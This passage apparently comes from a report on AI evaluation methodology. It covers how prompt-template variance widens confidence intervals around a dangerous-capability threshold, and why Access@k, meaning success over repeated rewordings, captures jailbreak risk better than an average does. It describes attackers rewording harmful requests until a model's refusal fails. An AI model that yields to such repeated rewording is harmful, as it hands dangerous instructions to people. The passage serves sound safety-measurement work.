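The omission matters most when a decision depends on whether a score is above or below a limit. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if a model reaches 50% on a test of dangerous knowledge, and it scores 46% on 1,000 items with one template. With a template standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error is 3.4 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 53%, so the developer can't conclude that the model is below the limit. The same average over ten templates would give an interval of about 42.4% to 49.6%, just below the limit. With only 100 items, the standard error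 would be at least 5 points no matter how many templates the developer used.

An average may also be the wrong summary for a safety test. Someone trying to get harmful instructions from a model can reword the request until it works. If each new wording has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed 64% of the time, so Access@k is closer to the actual risk than the average. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing the number of attempts before the test and reporting results for that number. They found no single safety protocol that developers apply consistently across leading models. Organizations differ in the attacks they consider, the number of attempts they allow and the judges they use, which makes their results hard to compare.

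There is little direct evidence on template error in safety tests. The experiments for PromptEval, ReliableEval and the accessibility measures mostly used tests of knowledge, mathematics and language. A model's standard deviation across templates on MMLU may poorly predict its standard deviation on a test where it often refuses to answer, because a new wording could change whether it refuses as well as whether it answers correctly. A developer who relies on a safety limit would need to measure template error on the safety test itself.
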